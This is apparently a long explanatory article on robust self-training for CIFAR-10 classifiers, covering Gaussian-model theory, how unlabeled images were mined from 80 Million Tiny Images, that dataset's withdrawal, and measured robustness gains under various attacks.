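The constant 288 is 72 times 4, whereas the estimate above raised the number of examples by a factor of only about 2.1. The difference comes from cautious bounds in the proof. The proof assumes only that the teacher's error rate is at most one third, and it allows for an unlucky sample in which up to 5/12 of the pseudo-labels are wrong. At that rate 1 − 2p is 1/6, and dividing by its square multiplies the number of examples by 36. A cautious bound on the total noise then doubles it. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of examples needed grows with d and ε, but it greatly overstates how many more are needed without labels.

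Uesato and colleagues proved that if σ is at most d^{1/4}/32, a single labeled example and a number of unlabeled examples proportional to ε²√d are enough to give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. In their proof, the constant of proportionality is 256 for ε between d^{−1/4}/4 and 1/4.

This result sounds stronger than that of Carmon and colleagues, but it applies to much easier data. In ten million dimensions, σ could be at most 1.76, compared with 100 in the worked example. The classes are then so far apart that the teacher is almost never wrong, and its single labeled example would already make it robust. A real gap between accuracy and robustness appears only in much higher dimensions. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues is better evidence that mediocre pseudo-labels are good enough, because it allows the teacher to be wrong a third of the time.

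### Finding the direction without a teacher

Zhai and colleagues showed that unlabeled examples can supply almost all the information needed, without any pseudo-labels. The two classes form clusters centered on μ and −μ, so the data vary most along the line between them. In the worked example, the variance along that line is 10,010,000, compared with 10,000 in every perpendicular direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. PCA alone does not show which end of that direction belongs to which class, but one labeled example is enough to determine this. Zhai and colleagues proved that this procedure has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, when σ is at most of order d^{1/4} and ε is at most one half.

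The proof for PCA uses a number of unlabeled examples proportional to d, whereas self-training needs a number proportional to √d. In ten million dimensions, d is about 3,000 times √d. But the theorem doesn't show that PCA would fail with fewer examples, so the difference may come from the proof rather than the method.

In this result, the unlabeled data determine where the boundary lies, and the label is needed only to identify which class is on each side. This depends on the difference between the classes being the main source of variation in the data. Photographs also vary a great deal in lighting and background, so their direction of greatest variation could easily be unrelated to the class.

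### When plain unlabeled examples barely help

*Unlabeled Data Help* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) seems to contradict all this. It calculates minimax rates, which describe how fast the best possible method's worst-case error falls as the amount of data grows. The inputs x₁ have d₁ coordinates, and some training examples also include d₂ attributes, x₂, that the classifier will not see at test time. In the paper's example, x₁ is a person's hairstyle, x₂ is their face and the label is their gender.

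Let N_lab be the number of labeled examples and N_pair the number that include both x₁ and x₂, whether labeled or not. The robust error above that of the best possible classifier then shrinks at best in proportion to

$$\min\left\{\frac{d_1}{N_{\text{lab}}},\;\; \frac{d_2}{N_{\text{lab}}} + \frac{d_1+d_2}{N_{\text{pair}}}\right\}$$

If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated once the class is known, the second expression improves to d₁/N_pair, so unlabeled examples with the extra attributes can speed up learning considerably. Robust self-training uses unlabeled examples with x₁ alone, and the number of these does not appear in the formula. According to Xing and colleagues, these examples can lower the error by a constant factor but cannot change the rate.

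Their simulation shows how small the benefit can be. It used five input coordinates, two extra attributes and 100 labeled examples, with attacks of ℓ2 length up to 0.1. The figures below are for 20,000 further examples, and give the robust error above that of the best classifier, in percentage points:

| Training | Excess robust error |
|---|---|
| 100 labeled examples only | 0.96 |
| Pseudo-labels from a teacher trained on the labels alone | 0.91 |
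| Pseudo-labels from a teacher that also used the extra attributes | 0.21 |
| True labels for all examples | 0.05 |

Ordinary pseudo-labels gave about a twentieth of the improvement that true labels would have given. With only 500 additional examples, a student taught by the teacher that used the extra attributes did worse than one trained on the 100 labels alone (1.26 points against 1.04).

The two theories are compatible because they apply under opposite conditions. Xing and colleagues assume that the dimension is small compared with the number of examples and that the class probabilities follow a known formula with unknown coefficients. In the worked example, the dimension is thousands of times larger than the number of examples.

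The pull towards the teacher's direction probably explains much of the contrast. For a student that averages, the pull has length 2σφ(s), where φ is the standard normal density. In the worked example this is about 48, compared with a signal (1 − 2p)μ of length 2,160, so the pull has little effect on the student. In the five-dimensional simulation it would be about 0.48, compared with a signal of 0.68. The student would then reproduce much of the error in the teacher's boundary, and more unlabeled data would not correct it.

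Xing and colleagues also tested their method on school portraits, using the center of each picture as the extra attributes and the rest as the input. Unlabeled portraits improved robust accuracy, but by less than in the simulation. They suggested that real images need far more unlabeled data than their main theorem requires, and that the attributes are harder to estimate because there are more of them.

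### Guarantees beyond the Gaussian model

Three other results don't assume Gaussian data, but their guarantees are less specific. Zhai and colleagues used the split between classification loss and smoothness loss to bound the robust error for any family of classifiers. With high probability, the robust error is at most the smoothness loss, plus the standard error on the labeled training data, plus terms that grow with the richness of the family and shrink with the number of labels. However, the smoothness loss in this bound is averaged over all possible inputs, and the theorem does not specify how many unlabeled examples are enough to estimate it.

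Najafi and colleagues gave a bound for a different attacker, who can shift the whole data distribution, changing some examples a lot and others not at all, as long as the average change stays within a limit. The bound holds when the labeled share of the data exceeds what they call the minimum supervision ratio. This ratio is low when the inputs contain a lot of information about the labels and the model family can express that relationship. It approaches 1 when the inputs contain no information about the labels.

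A learner can always meet the condition by weighting the possible classes pessimistically enough, because the required ratio is zero at the pessimistic extreme. However, pessimism raises the training loss, which is part of the bound, so the guarantee weakens as the condition gets easier to meet. Najafi and colleagues present this trade-off as a real feature of the problem, since badly used unlabeled data can do harm.

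In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) asked how many labels a learner needs if it must succeed on every distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the learner must reach low error with high probability. Their procedure follows the same three steps as robust self-training.

When unlabeled data are available, the number of labels needed for robust learning provably depends on a measure of complexity that can be arbitrarily smaller than the one governing fully supervised robust learning. This measure is the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible combination while keeping each point's label constant under all permitted alterations. The unlabeled pool must be about as large as the labeled set that a supervised method would need. In ordinary PAC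 learning, unlabeled data offer no comparable saving in labels in the worst case, which supports the idea that they are especially valuable for robustness. The result is cleanest when some classifier in the family makes no robust errors, and it does not address how much computation is needed.

### The distance to deep networks

The Gaussian theory differs from practice mainly in that its student never undergoes adversarial training. The student uses the same averaging rule as its teacher and becomes robust from more data alone. This works because μ is the best set of weights for both standard and robust accuracy in the worked example, so a better estimate of μ improves both. By contrast, the student network that Carmon and colleagues trained with the standard loss had no robustness. The theory explains why more inputs help, but not why a network needs an adversarial loss to benefit from them,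 or why that loss lowers standard accuracy.

Taken literally, the model does not match CIFAR-10's dimensions either. The gap between standard and robust learning requires the dimension d to be much larger than n₀/ε⁴. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.25 the condition would hold only if far fewer than 12 labeled images were enough for basic accuracy.

A network's mistakes also don't necessarily cancel. In the Gaussian model, the effect of wrong pseudo-labels is spread so evenly over ten million dimensions that they only weaken the signal. But a network that confuses certain trucks with cars will probably do so consistently, and a student flexible enough to memorize its training data can learn exactly the same confusion.

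The general bounds avoid the Gaussian assumptions but are too loose for large networks. The bounds from Zhai and colleagues and from Najafi and colleagues include a term for the richness of the model family, which typically grows with the ratio of weights to examples. A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights, while the CIFAR-10 experiments use 550,000 images. At that ratio, standard estimates of the term are too large for the bounds to guarantee anything.

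These theorems therefore can't predict how many unlabeled images a network needs or how much robustness it will gain. But if the Gaussian formula carried over to CIFAR-10, labels from a teacher with a 4% error rate would require only 18% more images than true labels, a prediction that experiments can check.

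## How were the 500,000 images chosen from 80 Million Tiny Images?

The Gaussian estimate assumes that the unlabeled examples belong to the same classes as the labeled ones. CIFAR-10 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so that collection was the natural place to look for more images of its classes. But most of the collection shows none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so both groups had to filter it. Their filters relied on labels, even though the images they selected are called "unlabeled".

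### A collection built from search results

Tiny Images contains 79,302,017 color images. According to *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*, scientists at MIT compiled it in 2006 by searching the internet for images associated with words in WordNet, a Princeton database of word relationships. They sent about 75,000 words to several image search engines and shrank every result to 32 by 32 pixels, without checking whether the results matched the words.

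The search word is therefore a poor label. Carmon and colleagues looked at random images whose keywords also occur in CIFAR-10 and found that many showed none of its ten classes. Such keywords account for only about 590,000 images, or 0.7% of the collection. The people who labeled CIFAR-10 were much stricter than a search engine. Uesato and colleagues point out that these labelers rejected line drawings and accepted an image only if it showed a single instance of the object.

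### The 500K set

Carmon and colleagues trained a separate network to find relevant images. It was a WRN-28-10, like their teacher and student, but it had eleven classes: the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used one million images drawn at random from those whose keywords do not appear in CIFAR-10.

Each training batch had 128 images from the eleventh class and 128 from CIFAR-10, or about 13 per CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues multiplied the loss on the eleventh class by 0.1, which gave it about the same total weight as each of the other ten. Over 117,000 updates, training used each CIFAR-10 image about 300 times and each of the million other images about 15 times.

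They tested how well the network could tell the two sources apart, using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 new images from the rest of the collection. This accuracy began to fall towards the end of training, so they used an earlier version of the network, which scored 93.8%. The test images therefore had a small part in choosing the selection network, but this probably made little difference, because the choice was only between versions of one network and did not involve the test images' classes.

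The network was 93.8% accurate, but relevant images are rare in Tiny Images. If it wrongly accepted 6.2% of the candidates, it would let in about four million irrelevant images, eight times the intended size of the whole set. Carmon and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates by confidence and kept only the top of the list.

Before ranking, they removed every image that was too similar to a CIFAR-10 test image, meaning that the ℓ2 distance between their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255, was below 2000. That distance equals a difference of about 36 in each of an image's 3,072 values. This left 65,807,640 candidates. For each of the ten classes, they then took the 50,000 images that the network most confidently assigned to it.

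The pseudo-labels for all 500,000 images came from the teacher, not from the selection network. The teacher had no eleventh class, so it assigned every image to one of the ten animal and vehicle classes, whatever the image showed.

### Wrong frogs and deer

Carmon and colleagues noted that many of the selected "frog" and "deer" images showed neither frogs nor deer. They estimated that 90 to 95% of the whole set was relevant, but they gave no count to support this, so the estimate is probably an impression from looking at samples.

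If the estimate is right, between 25,000 and 50,000 images belong to none of the ten classes. If all of these were among the 100,000 images labeled frog or deer, a quarter to a half of the images in those two classes would be mislabeled. The true share is probably lower, since other classes must contain some errors too, but it could still be much higher than the overall error rate.

The likely cause is that Tiny Images has too few frogs and deer. When Uesato and colleagues searched it by keyword, they found about a million images for dogs but only 50,000 for deer or frogs, and keywords are often wrong. Filling a quota of 50,000 per class requires only the clearest dogs, but for frogs it means going far enough down the list to include other things. Carmon and colleagues also remarked that Tiny Images does not have many more than 500,000 relevant images, at least if the classes stay balanced.

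The researchers thought that tuning the selection network more carefully would probably have given better images, but they decided against it for two reasons. First, including some irrelevant images makes the experiment more like other uses of the method, where the unlabeled data can't be expected to be perfectly clean. Second, they wanted a fair comparison with TRADES, so they avoided selecting images with a more advanced network than the one they were testing.

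### The 80m@N sets

For each CIFAR-10 class, Uesato and colleagues first kept the images found by searching for narrower terms under the class name in WordNet, such as "spaniel" under "dog". CIFAR-10's own candidate images were gathered the same way. This keyword filter and the removal of near-copies of test images left about two million images.

Uesato and colleagues then used a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, with 96.0% standard accuracy, to check each image against its keyword. For example, they kept an image found under "spaniel" only if the network gave "dog" a probability above 0.5. They ranked the remaining images in each class by this probability and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 to form the sets 80m@100K, 80m@200K and 80m@500K.

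Some classes had fewer than 50,000 images above the limit, so Uesato and colleagues repeated randomly chosen images from those classes to keep the largest set balanced. The 80m@500K set therefore contains fewer than 500,000 different images.

| | 500K set | 80m@N sets |
|---|---|---|
| Images considered | The whole collection | Images found under terms for the ten classes |
| Measure of similarity to test images | Pixel distance | Distance between GIST descriptors |
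| Images excluded as too similar | About 13.5 million | About 1 million |
| Test of relevance | Confidence of a network with an eleventh class | Keyword, and a ten-class network's confidence above 0.5 |
| Images per class | 50,000 | 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 |
| If a class runs short | Less convincing images fill the quota | Repeated images fill the quota |

The two largest sets have the same nominal size but different content, and they did not work equally well. The keyword rule probably excluded many odd images that a network alone would have accepted with confidence, but it also excluded every relevant image collected under an unrelated search word. Uesato and colleagues tried no alternative to their procedure and called better ways of using uncurated data an important and neglected subject.

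### Copies of test images

The same photograph can appear on many websites, so a collection built from search results is likely to contain several versions of it, cropped or compressed differently. If one version is a CIFAR-10 test image and another is in the unlabeled pool, the student trains to resist attacks on almost the same image it is later tested on, so its robust accuracy partly reflects memorization.

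In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues had removed only exact duplicates of test images. After they also removed near-duplicates, robust accuracy was about 0.5 to 2 points lower in all their experiments, a net change of 50 to 200 of the 10,000 test images. This difference is large for the field. With a network of the same size, the corrected advantage of UAT++ over TRADES under the MultiTargeted attack was only 0.77 points.

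The researchers found near-duplicates using GIST descriptors, which summarize an image's overall layout and depend less on exact pixel values. They removed every image within a GIST distance of 0.28 of a test image, then checked for remaining copies by viewing random samples beside their nearest test images. The rule excluded about a hundred images for every test image, and most of these cannot have been copies of the same photograph. Part of the drop in robust accuracy may therefore come from losing images that were not copies but were useful because they resembled the test images.

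The pixel rule of Carmon and colleagues excluded far more, about 1,350 images per test image. Many of these were probably plain images, since two pictures of small objects on a pale background can have similar pixel values without showing the same thing. The rule may also have excluded some useful images, such as aircraft against a clear sky. They checked by eye that images beyond the limit were substantially different from the test images. This is the check that matters for leakage, because a limit that is too strict only discards usable images.

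The limit is also large compared with the attack. Changing every pixel value by 8 steps moves an image an ℓ2 distance of about 443, so the attacker can move a test image no farther than that. The student trains on versions of each unlabeled image altered within the same distance. Since every unlabeled image is at least 2000 from every test image, the student never trains on an image that the attacker could produce from a test image, at least before any cropping or mirroring.

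Filtering by pixel distance could miss altered copies of test images, because shifting or mirroring a photograph can change most of its pixel values. GIST descriptors tolerate small shifts better, but they also treat a mirrored image as a different image. Training mirrors images at random, so it would often restore a mirrored copy to the test image's orientation. Neither group reported how many such copies remained.

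### How unlabeled are the unlabeled images?

Both groups called the selected images unlabeled, which is right in the sense that nobody labeled them by hand. Uesato and colleagues also called their source uncurated, which is true of Tiny Images but less true of the sets they drew from it. Both groups selected images using a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and fixed the number of images per class in advance.

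In the main experiments, selecting the images required no additional labels. The selection used the same 50,000 labels that trained the teacher and the student, so anyone with those labels could have repeated it.

The experiments with fewer labels are harder to interpret. In one, Carmon and colleagues kept only 2,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a new teacher on them, but the 500,000 extra images had still been chosen using all 50,000 labels. The unlabeled pool also included the rest of CIFAR-10, and people had already checked that each of those images showed one of the ten classes. Uesato and colleagues similarly combined 4,000 labels with images from 80m@200K, which they had selected with a network trained on the full set.

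Carmon and colleagues acknowledged the problem but said the selection stands in for having unlabeled images that are mostly relevant to begin with. They also expected a slightly worse selection to make little difference, because in a separate experiment their method had tolerated a moderate share of irrelevant images. Their defense is reasonable for an experiment meant to measure the effect of less accurate pseudo-labels, but it does not show that someone with 2,000 labels and a raw collection of web images would get the same result. A selection network trained on 2,000 labels would probably be much worse than one trained on 50,000.

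The keywords add another kind of supervision to the 80m@N sets. If an image found under "spaniel" has a probability above 0.5 for "dog", then "dog" must be the network's most probable class. A teacher with the same predictions as this network would therefore give every selected image the class of its search word. An image would be mislabeled only if the search engine and the network made the same mistake. The pseudo-labels are probably more accurate than the network's 96.0% standard accuracy implies, although keywords alone are unreliable.

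Carmon and colleagues used keywords to exclude images from the eleventh class, although they wrote that they did not use keywords at all. The exclusion can't have mattered much, because without it only about 7,400 of the million random images would have had a keyword that occurs in CIFAR-10.

In both collections, choosing images by confidence favors clear, typical examples, which the teacher is likely to label correctly, and leaves out difficult ones. The estimate that the teacher would mislabel 20,000 of 500,000 images assumed that they were as difficult as the test images, so the true number may be lower among the relevant images in the 500K set. The irrelevant images have no correct label, and based on Carmon and colleagues' estimate, they could easily outnumber the relevant images that the teacher mislabels.

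The source was also unusually convenient, because CIFAR-10 and the extra images came from the same search engines and were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in the same way. This is realistic in some fields. For example, a hospital that labels a sample of its scans also has unlabeled scans from the same machines. It is less typical for someone who hopes to enlarge a small labeled collection from the open web.

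### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

About a year after both papers appeared, the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection because of an audit by Prabhu and Birhane (2020). The audit, *Large image datasets*, mainly concerned ImageNet but also examined collections that had taken their categories from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane showed that Tiny Images used racist and sexist slurs as categories and that nobody had audited it before. They also quoted its creators' estimate that 23% of the images, or about 18 million, contained people, and counted none as obtained with consent.

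VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a single racial slur, and that the collection included photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent. Bill Freeman and Antonio Torralba of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University announced the dataset's withdrawal in a letter on MIT's website. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (July 1, 2020) reproduced the statement.

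In it, the creators apologized and blamed the automated collection procedure, which had relied on nouns from WordNet. They said they could not repair the dataset because it was too large and its images were often too small for people to recognize their contents. They added that manual inspection, even if feasible, would not guarantee the removal of every offensive image. The dataset would stay offline, and they asked researchers to stop using it and to "delete any existing copies of the dataset that may have been downloaded." *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) used the case as an example of the limits of very large datasets, since a small number of harmful images had canceled the advantage of having so many.

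Robust self-training did not use the offensive categories as labels, because every pseudo-label was one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Most of the selected images probably show animals and vehicles. But no person checked all 500,000, and the irrelevant ones could show anything in the wider collection, including people who never agreed to appear in it.

Both groups had released their selections before the withdrawal. Carmon and colleagues put their data on GitHub and CodaLab, a site for sharing experiments, and Uesato and colleagues put all the 80m@N sets on GitHub. The statement had no separate instructions for subsets, but a selection of 500,000 images is a partial copy, so the request to delete copies presumably applies to it. Taking the original offline did not remove these copies. It is uncertain whether the downloads are still available in 2026 and how much recent work uses them.

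The human-labeled subsets have remained in use. CIFAR-100 also comes from Tiny Images, and the 2026 *VanillaBench* comparison still reported results on it. Prabhu and Birhane had noted that both CIFAR collections were connected to Tiny Images, but the creators of Tiny Images did not ask anyone in their statement to stop using either CIFAR collection.

The withdrawal also limits what researchers can check. Anyone with the 500K set can count the images that actually show frogs, or search for mirrored copies of test images. But repeating the selection with a different confidence limit or a stricter rule for duplicates would require the original 79.3 million images, which the dataset's creators have asked everyone to delete.

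## How much robustness did the mined images add?

Adding images from Tiny Images made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust, but the size of the gain depends on the attack and the baseline classifier. In the best-controlled experiments, robust accuracy usually rose by seven to eight percentage points. Robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 unless another size is given.

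### The results of 2019

The RST network of Carmon and colleagues was 62.5% accurate under their 40-step PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and its standard accuracy was also higher (89.7% against 84.9%). If anything, the comparison was unfavorable to RST, because the TRADES network was deeper (a WRN-34-10) and the researchers had tuned the attack to be as damaging as possible to their own network. RST's robust accuracy varied by about 0.1 points either way over three training runs, and it fell to 62.3% when the attack used 20 restarts instead of five. RST also had higher robust accuracy than TRADES at smaller and larger perturbation sizes.

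RST and TRADES scored about the same under the Carlini and Wagner attack, with 64.9% and 65.0% on 1,000 random test images. But PGD lowered the TRADES network's accuracy almost ten points further than this attack did, so these scores are weak evidence of how robust either network is.

The best network from Uesato and colleagues was a WRN-106 trained with UAT++ using the 80m@200K set. Its accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack was 56.30%, compared with 52.58% for the published TRADES network.

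Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had already pretrained a network adversarially on ImageNet, whose images have human labels, before training it on CIFAR-10. Their network scored 57.4% under an ordinary PGD attack but 52.9% under one with 1,000 restarts, measured on a tenth of the test images. Unlabeled images resembling the test set apparently improved robustness more than labeled images of other things, although the training methods also differed.

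### What stronger attacks left of the gains

AutoAttack lowered the RST network's score from 62.5% to 59.53%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a large study by Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), includes this leaderboard figure. MultiTargeted lowered the TRADES network's score by about as much, from 55.4% to 52.58%, so RST still led by about seven points.

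These two scores come from different attacks, but strong attacks give very similar scores on the RST network. The network scored 59.47% when Gowal and colleagues attacked it with a combination of MultiTargeted and the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

The gain from UAT++ shrank more under a stronger attack. At a depth of 34 layers, UAT++ with the 80m@200K set led TRADES by 5.07 points under 20-step FGSM but by only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted. Switching to MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 8.8 points for UAT++ and 4.5 points for TRADES.

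The attack that Uesato and colleagues used during training may explain much of this. It maximized a margin loss, which compares the network's raw score for the true class with its highest score for any other class. They chose this loss because it made the attack converge faster. Gowal and colleagues later compared it with the usual classification loss, using plain adversarial training and the 500K set:

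| Loss used by the training attack | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD | Robust accuracy, combined strong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| Margin loss | 61.53% | 55.18% |

The two networks looked equally robust under the weaker attack, but the one trained with the margin loss was over three points worse under the stronger ones. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful for finding harmful alterations, even though those alterations still exist. With the TRADES loss, the margin attack lowered measured robustness by 1.6 points.

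Uesato and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found little. An attack that uses no gradients did less damage than PGD, leaving their best network at 64.9% accuracy. However, they found signs of masking on some of the images where MultiTargeted succeeded and PGD failed. The small gain over TRADES may therefore come as much from the training attack as from the images.

The ranking of the two 2019 methods also depends on the attack. Under 20-step attacks, RST scored 63.1% and the best UAT++ network 63.65%. Under the strongest attack reported for each, RST scored 59.53% and UAT++ 56.30%, even though the UAT++ network was almost four times as deep.

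### Separating the images from the recipe

The published TRADES network differs from RST in more than its training images, so Carmon and colleagues isolated the effect of the images by training a WRN-28-10 on only the 50,000 labeled images, with the same settings as RST. Its robust accuracy reached only 50.8% because of robust overfitting, which also occurred with the settings from the TRADES paper. They saw no overfitting with the 500K set.

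A network that has overfitted makes a poor baseline because early stopping would have improved it at no cost. When Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES settings and kept the version with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, it scored 54.1%. The apparent benefit of the images varies by a factor of two with the choice of baseline:

| Network trained on labeled images only | Robust accuracy | Lead of RST |
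|---|---|---|
| RST settings, as reported in the augmentation experiment | 47.5% | 15.0 points |
| RST settings, as reported in the overfitting experiment | 50.8% | 11.7 points |
| TRADES settings with early stopping | 54.1% | 8.4 points |
| Published TRADES network (WRN-34-10) | 55.4% | 7.1 points |

The first two rows apparently describe the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain why the results differ by 3.3 points.

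Gowal and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training WRN-28-10 networks with and without the 500K set, stopping each run early using separate validation images, and testing them all with the combined strong attacks. They also tried MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

| Training loss | Labeled images only | With the 500K set | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
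| Plain adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 points |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.5 points |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.3 points |

Each figure for plain adversarial training comes from ten runs, which varied by about a quarter of a point. The 7.6-point gain is far larger than that variation. Early stopping also rules out the simplest version of the overfitting explanation.

The runs with extra images also trained for longer and used larger batches, but neither difference explains the gain. With only labeled images, doubling the training length lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.16%. The best batch size for labeled images gave 51.68%, which is still 6.7 points below the result with the extra images.

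The extra images delayed overfitting but didn't eliminate it. Gowal and colleagues measured training length by the number of images processed, counting 50,000 as one pass. With the 500K set, robust accuracy rose from 57.37% after 200 passes to 58.41% after 400, then fell to 56.98% in a run of 800, despite early stopping. The original RST student had trained for the equivalent of 200 passes, so Carmon and colleagues were probably right that longer training would have helped a little.

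The same images improved ordinary recognition only slightly. The student trained with the standard loss was just 0.4 points more accurate than its teacher, and it had no robustness. The images helped much more when the student was trained for robustness, as both groups had predicted.

### Could distorted copies have done the same?

Data augmentation adds variety by altering the labeled images, so it needs no new ones. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular methods: Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies combinations of distortions that an automated search has found useful. AutoAugment can raise the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 from 96.0% to 97.4%, a larger improvement than the 500K set gave.

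In adversarial training, neither Cutout nor AutoAugment came close to RST. Cutout raised robust accuracy from the overfitted baseline of 47.5% to 51.2%, while AutoAugment left it at 47.4%. Cutout reduced the overfitting but still did worse than early stopping alone. In the noise-based version of training, certified accuracy barely changed with either method.

These baselines may have overfitted, which would make the test unfair to augmentation, but Gowal and colleagues used early stopping and reached a similar conclusion. AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix all lowered robust accuracy, with or without the 500K set. RandAugment lowered it most, from 50.80% to 47.37% on labeled images alone and from 58.41% to 52.48% with the extra images. Gowal and colleagues used default settings developed mostly for ImageNet and thought that these methods would need further tuning.

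A possible reason is that a distorted photograph of a truck still shows the same truck from the same angle, while new photographs add trucks the network has never seen. Strong distortions also make the training images harder to fit, and adversarial training already makes them hard to fit.

### The number of images

Carmon and colleagues repeated their experiment with random subsets of the 500K set. With 100,000 images, the gain over TRADES was roughly half as large as with all 500,000. With 40,000 images, the student did worse than the TRADES network, which was trained without extra images.

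This last result is probably due to the training settings. The researchers used the same settings for every subset, and suspected that these did not suit so few unlabeled images. In the noise-based version, they adjusted the training length for each subset, and certified accuracy rose every time they added images.

The gains mostly flattened as the number of images grew, even on a logarithmic scale, so another seven points would seem to require an enormous collection. But Carmon and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating, since they had not tuned the training for each size. They concluded only that the benefit probably leveled off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, and they expected that number to rise with better networks and more computing power.

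Gowal and colleagues went beyond 500,000. They selected new sets of three sizes from Tiny Images, each containing the smaller ones, and used them for plain adversarial training:

| Unlabeled images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.80% |
| 200,000 | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 58.89% |

The first 200,000 images added 6.5 points and the next 300,000 added 1.8. The selection network was most confident about the first 200,000, so image quality changed along with quantity.

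Robustness was 0.23 points lower with the second half-million images than without them. Gowal and colleagues attributed the drop to less relevant images, but it is within the usual variation between runs. Unlabeled images also made up half of every batch regardless of the size of the set, so training used each image in the largest set half as often as each image in the 500,000-image set.

When the researchers increased the unlabeled share of each batch to 70%, robust accuracy rose by 1.32 points with the million-image set, to about 60.2%, and by 0.95 points with the original 500K set, to about 59.4%. They did not report this test for their own set of 500,000, so it is unclear whether adding the second 500,000 images did any harm. Uesato and colleagues saw a much larger drop with their own biggest set.

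### How much weight to give the unlabeled images

Gowal and colleagues found that a 70% share of pseudo-labeled images worked best for both sets. With the 500K set, training then uses each pseudo-labeled image about 0.23 times as often as each labeled one. The original RST used 0.1 times, which was apparently too low. Increasing the share of labeled images instead gradually lowered robust accuracy until it matched training without extra images.

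Small changes in how the images were chosen also seemed to matter. The new set of 500,000 gave 59.12%, compared with 58.41% for the original, even though the network used to create it was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 (95.86% against 96.0%). The improvement therefore probably came from the choice of images, not from better pseudo-labels. The comparison slightly favors the new set, because its figure comes from the better of two runs on validation images, while the original's summarizes ten runs.

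Gowal and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which gives part of the target probability to classes other than the pseudo-label. This should make the student less confident in labels the teacher got wrong. At all five strengths they tried, robust accuracy was between 57.65% and 58.10%, lower than without smoothing. The drop was small and not consistently related to the amount of smoothing, so the clearest conclusion is that smoothing didn't help.

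### Larger networks

After adding hundreds of thousands of extra training images, Uesato and colleagues found that their network could no longer resist attacks even on much of its training set, so they tried deeper networks. Robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack rose from 53.35% with 34 layers to 55.04% with 70 and 56.30% with 106.

Depth thus accounts for about three of the 3.7 points by which their best network beat TRADES. They did not train equally deep networks without the extra images, so their experiment can't show whether depth would have helped as much without those images.

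Gowal and colleagues found that larger networks helped almost as much without the extra images as with them. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-46-20 added 2.4 points of robust accuracy on labeled images alone and 2.7 points with the 500K set. Depth helped somewhat more than width. A WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as the shallower, wider WRN-28-20, but its robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher without the extra images and 0.66 points higher with them.

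Some other changes helped less once the extra images were available:

| Change to plain adversarial training | Gain, labeled images only | Gain, with the 500K set |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the network's weights over recent updates | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Making the training attack 20% larger | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Removing the color from a fifth of the images | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |

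These changes probably reduce overfitting, which the extra images already partly reduce. This explanation is tentative because the differences are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. By contrast, Swish, a smoother alternative to the usual activation function, helped more when the extra images were used, adding 1.1 points.

Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging and Swish in a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights, more than seven times as many as a WRN-28-10. Under AutoAttack, it scored 57.20% with labeled images only and 65.88% with images they selected from Tiny Images, a gain of 8.7 points. With the original 500K set, the gain was 7.9 points under the combined attacks. The learning-rate schedule and batch size also differed between the runs with and without extra images, so these gains are less precisely controlled than those for the smaller network.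 Still, there is no sign that a better recipe made the extra images redundant.

The improved recipe also helped by itself. Without any extra images, the large network was more robust than the best UAT++ network of 2019. A WRN-28-10 trained with the recipe and extra images scored 62.80%, 3.3 points above the original RST network of the same size. The extra images also helped against a different kind of attack, raising the large network's robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53% for alterations with an ℓ2 length of up to 128/255.

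### Certified accuracy

The noise-based version of RST provides independent evidence that the images help, because no new attack can overturn its certificates. With the 500K set, Carmon and colleagues certified 63.8% of test images against every alteration of up to 2/255 per pixel value, compared with 58.6% using labeled images only. Standard accuracy was 80.7% with the 500K set and 77.9% without it.

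The baseline is also more reliable here. Noise-based training on the labeled images did not overfit, and training two or four times as long did not improve the results, so a badly trained baseline is unlikely to explain the 5.2-point gain.

For ℓ2 alterations, the 500K set raised certified accuracy by three to five points, depending on the radius. RST beat the best previously published results by about ten points, but roughly half of that gain came from a larger network, different training settings and the penalty for predictions that change under noise. On a smaller network, replacing ordinary training on noisy images with this penalty raised certified accuracy by 13 points at a radius of 0.5 and lowered standard accuracy by about three points.

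At 2/255, RST roughly matched the best earlier certified result, 63.6% from an ensemble of networks by Wong and colleagues. The ensemble's standard accuracy was 64.1%, more than 16 points below RST's.

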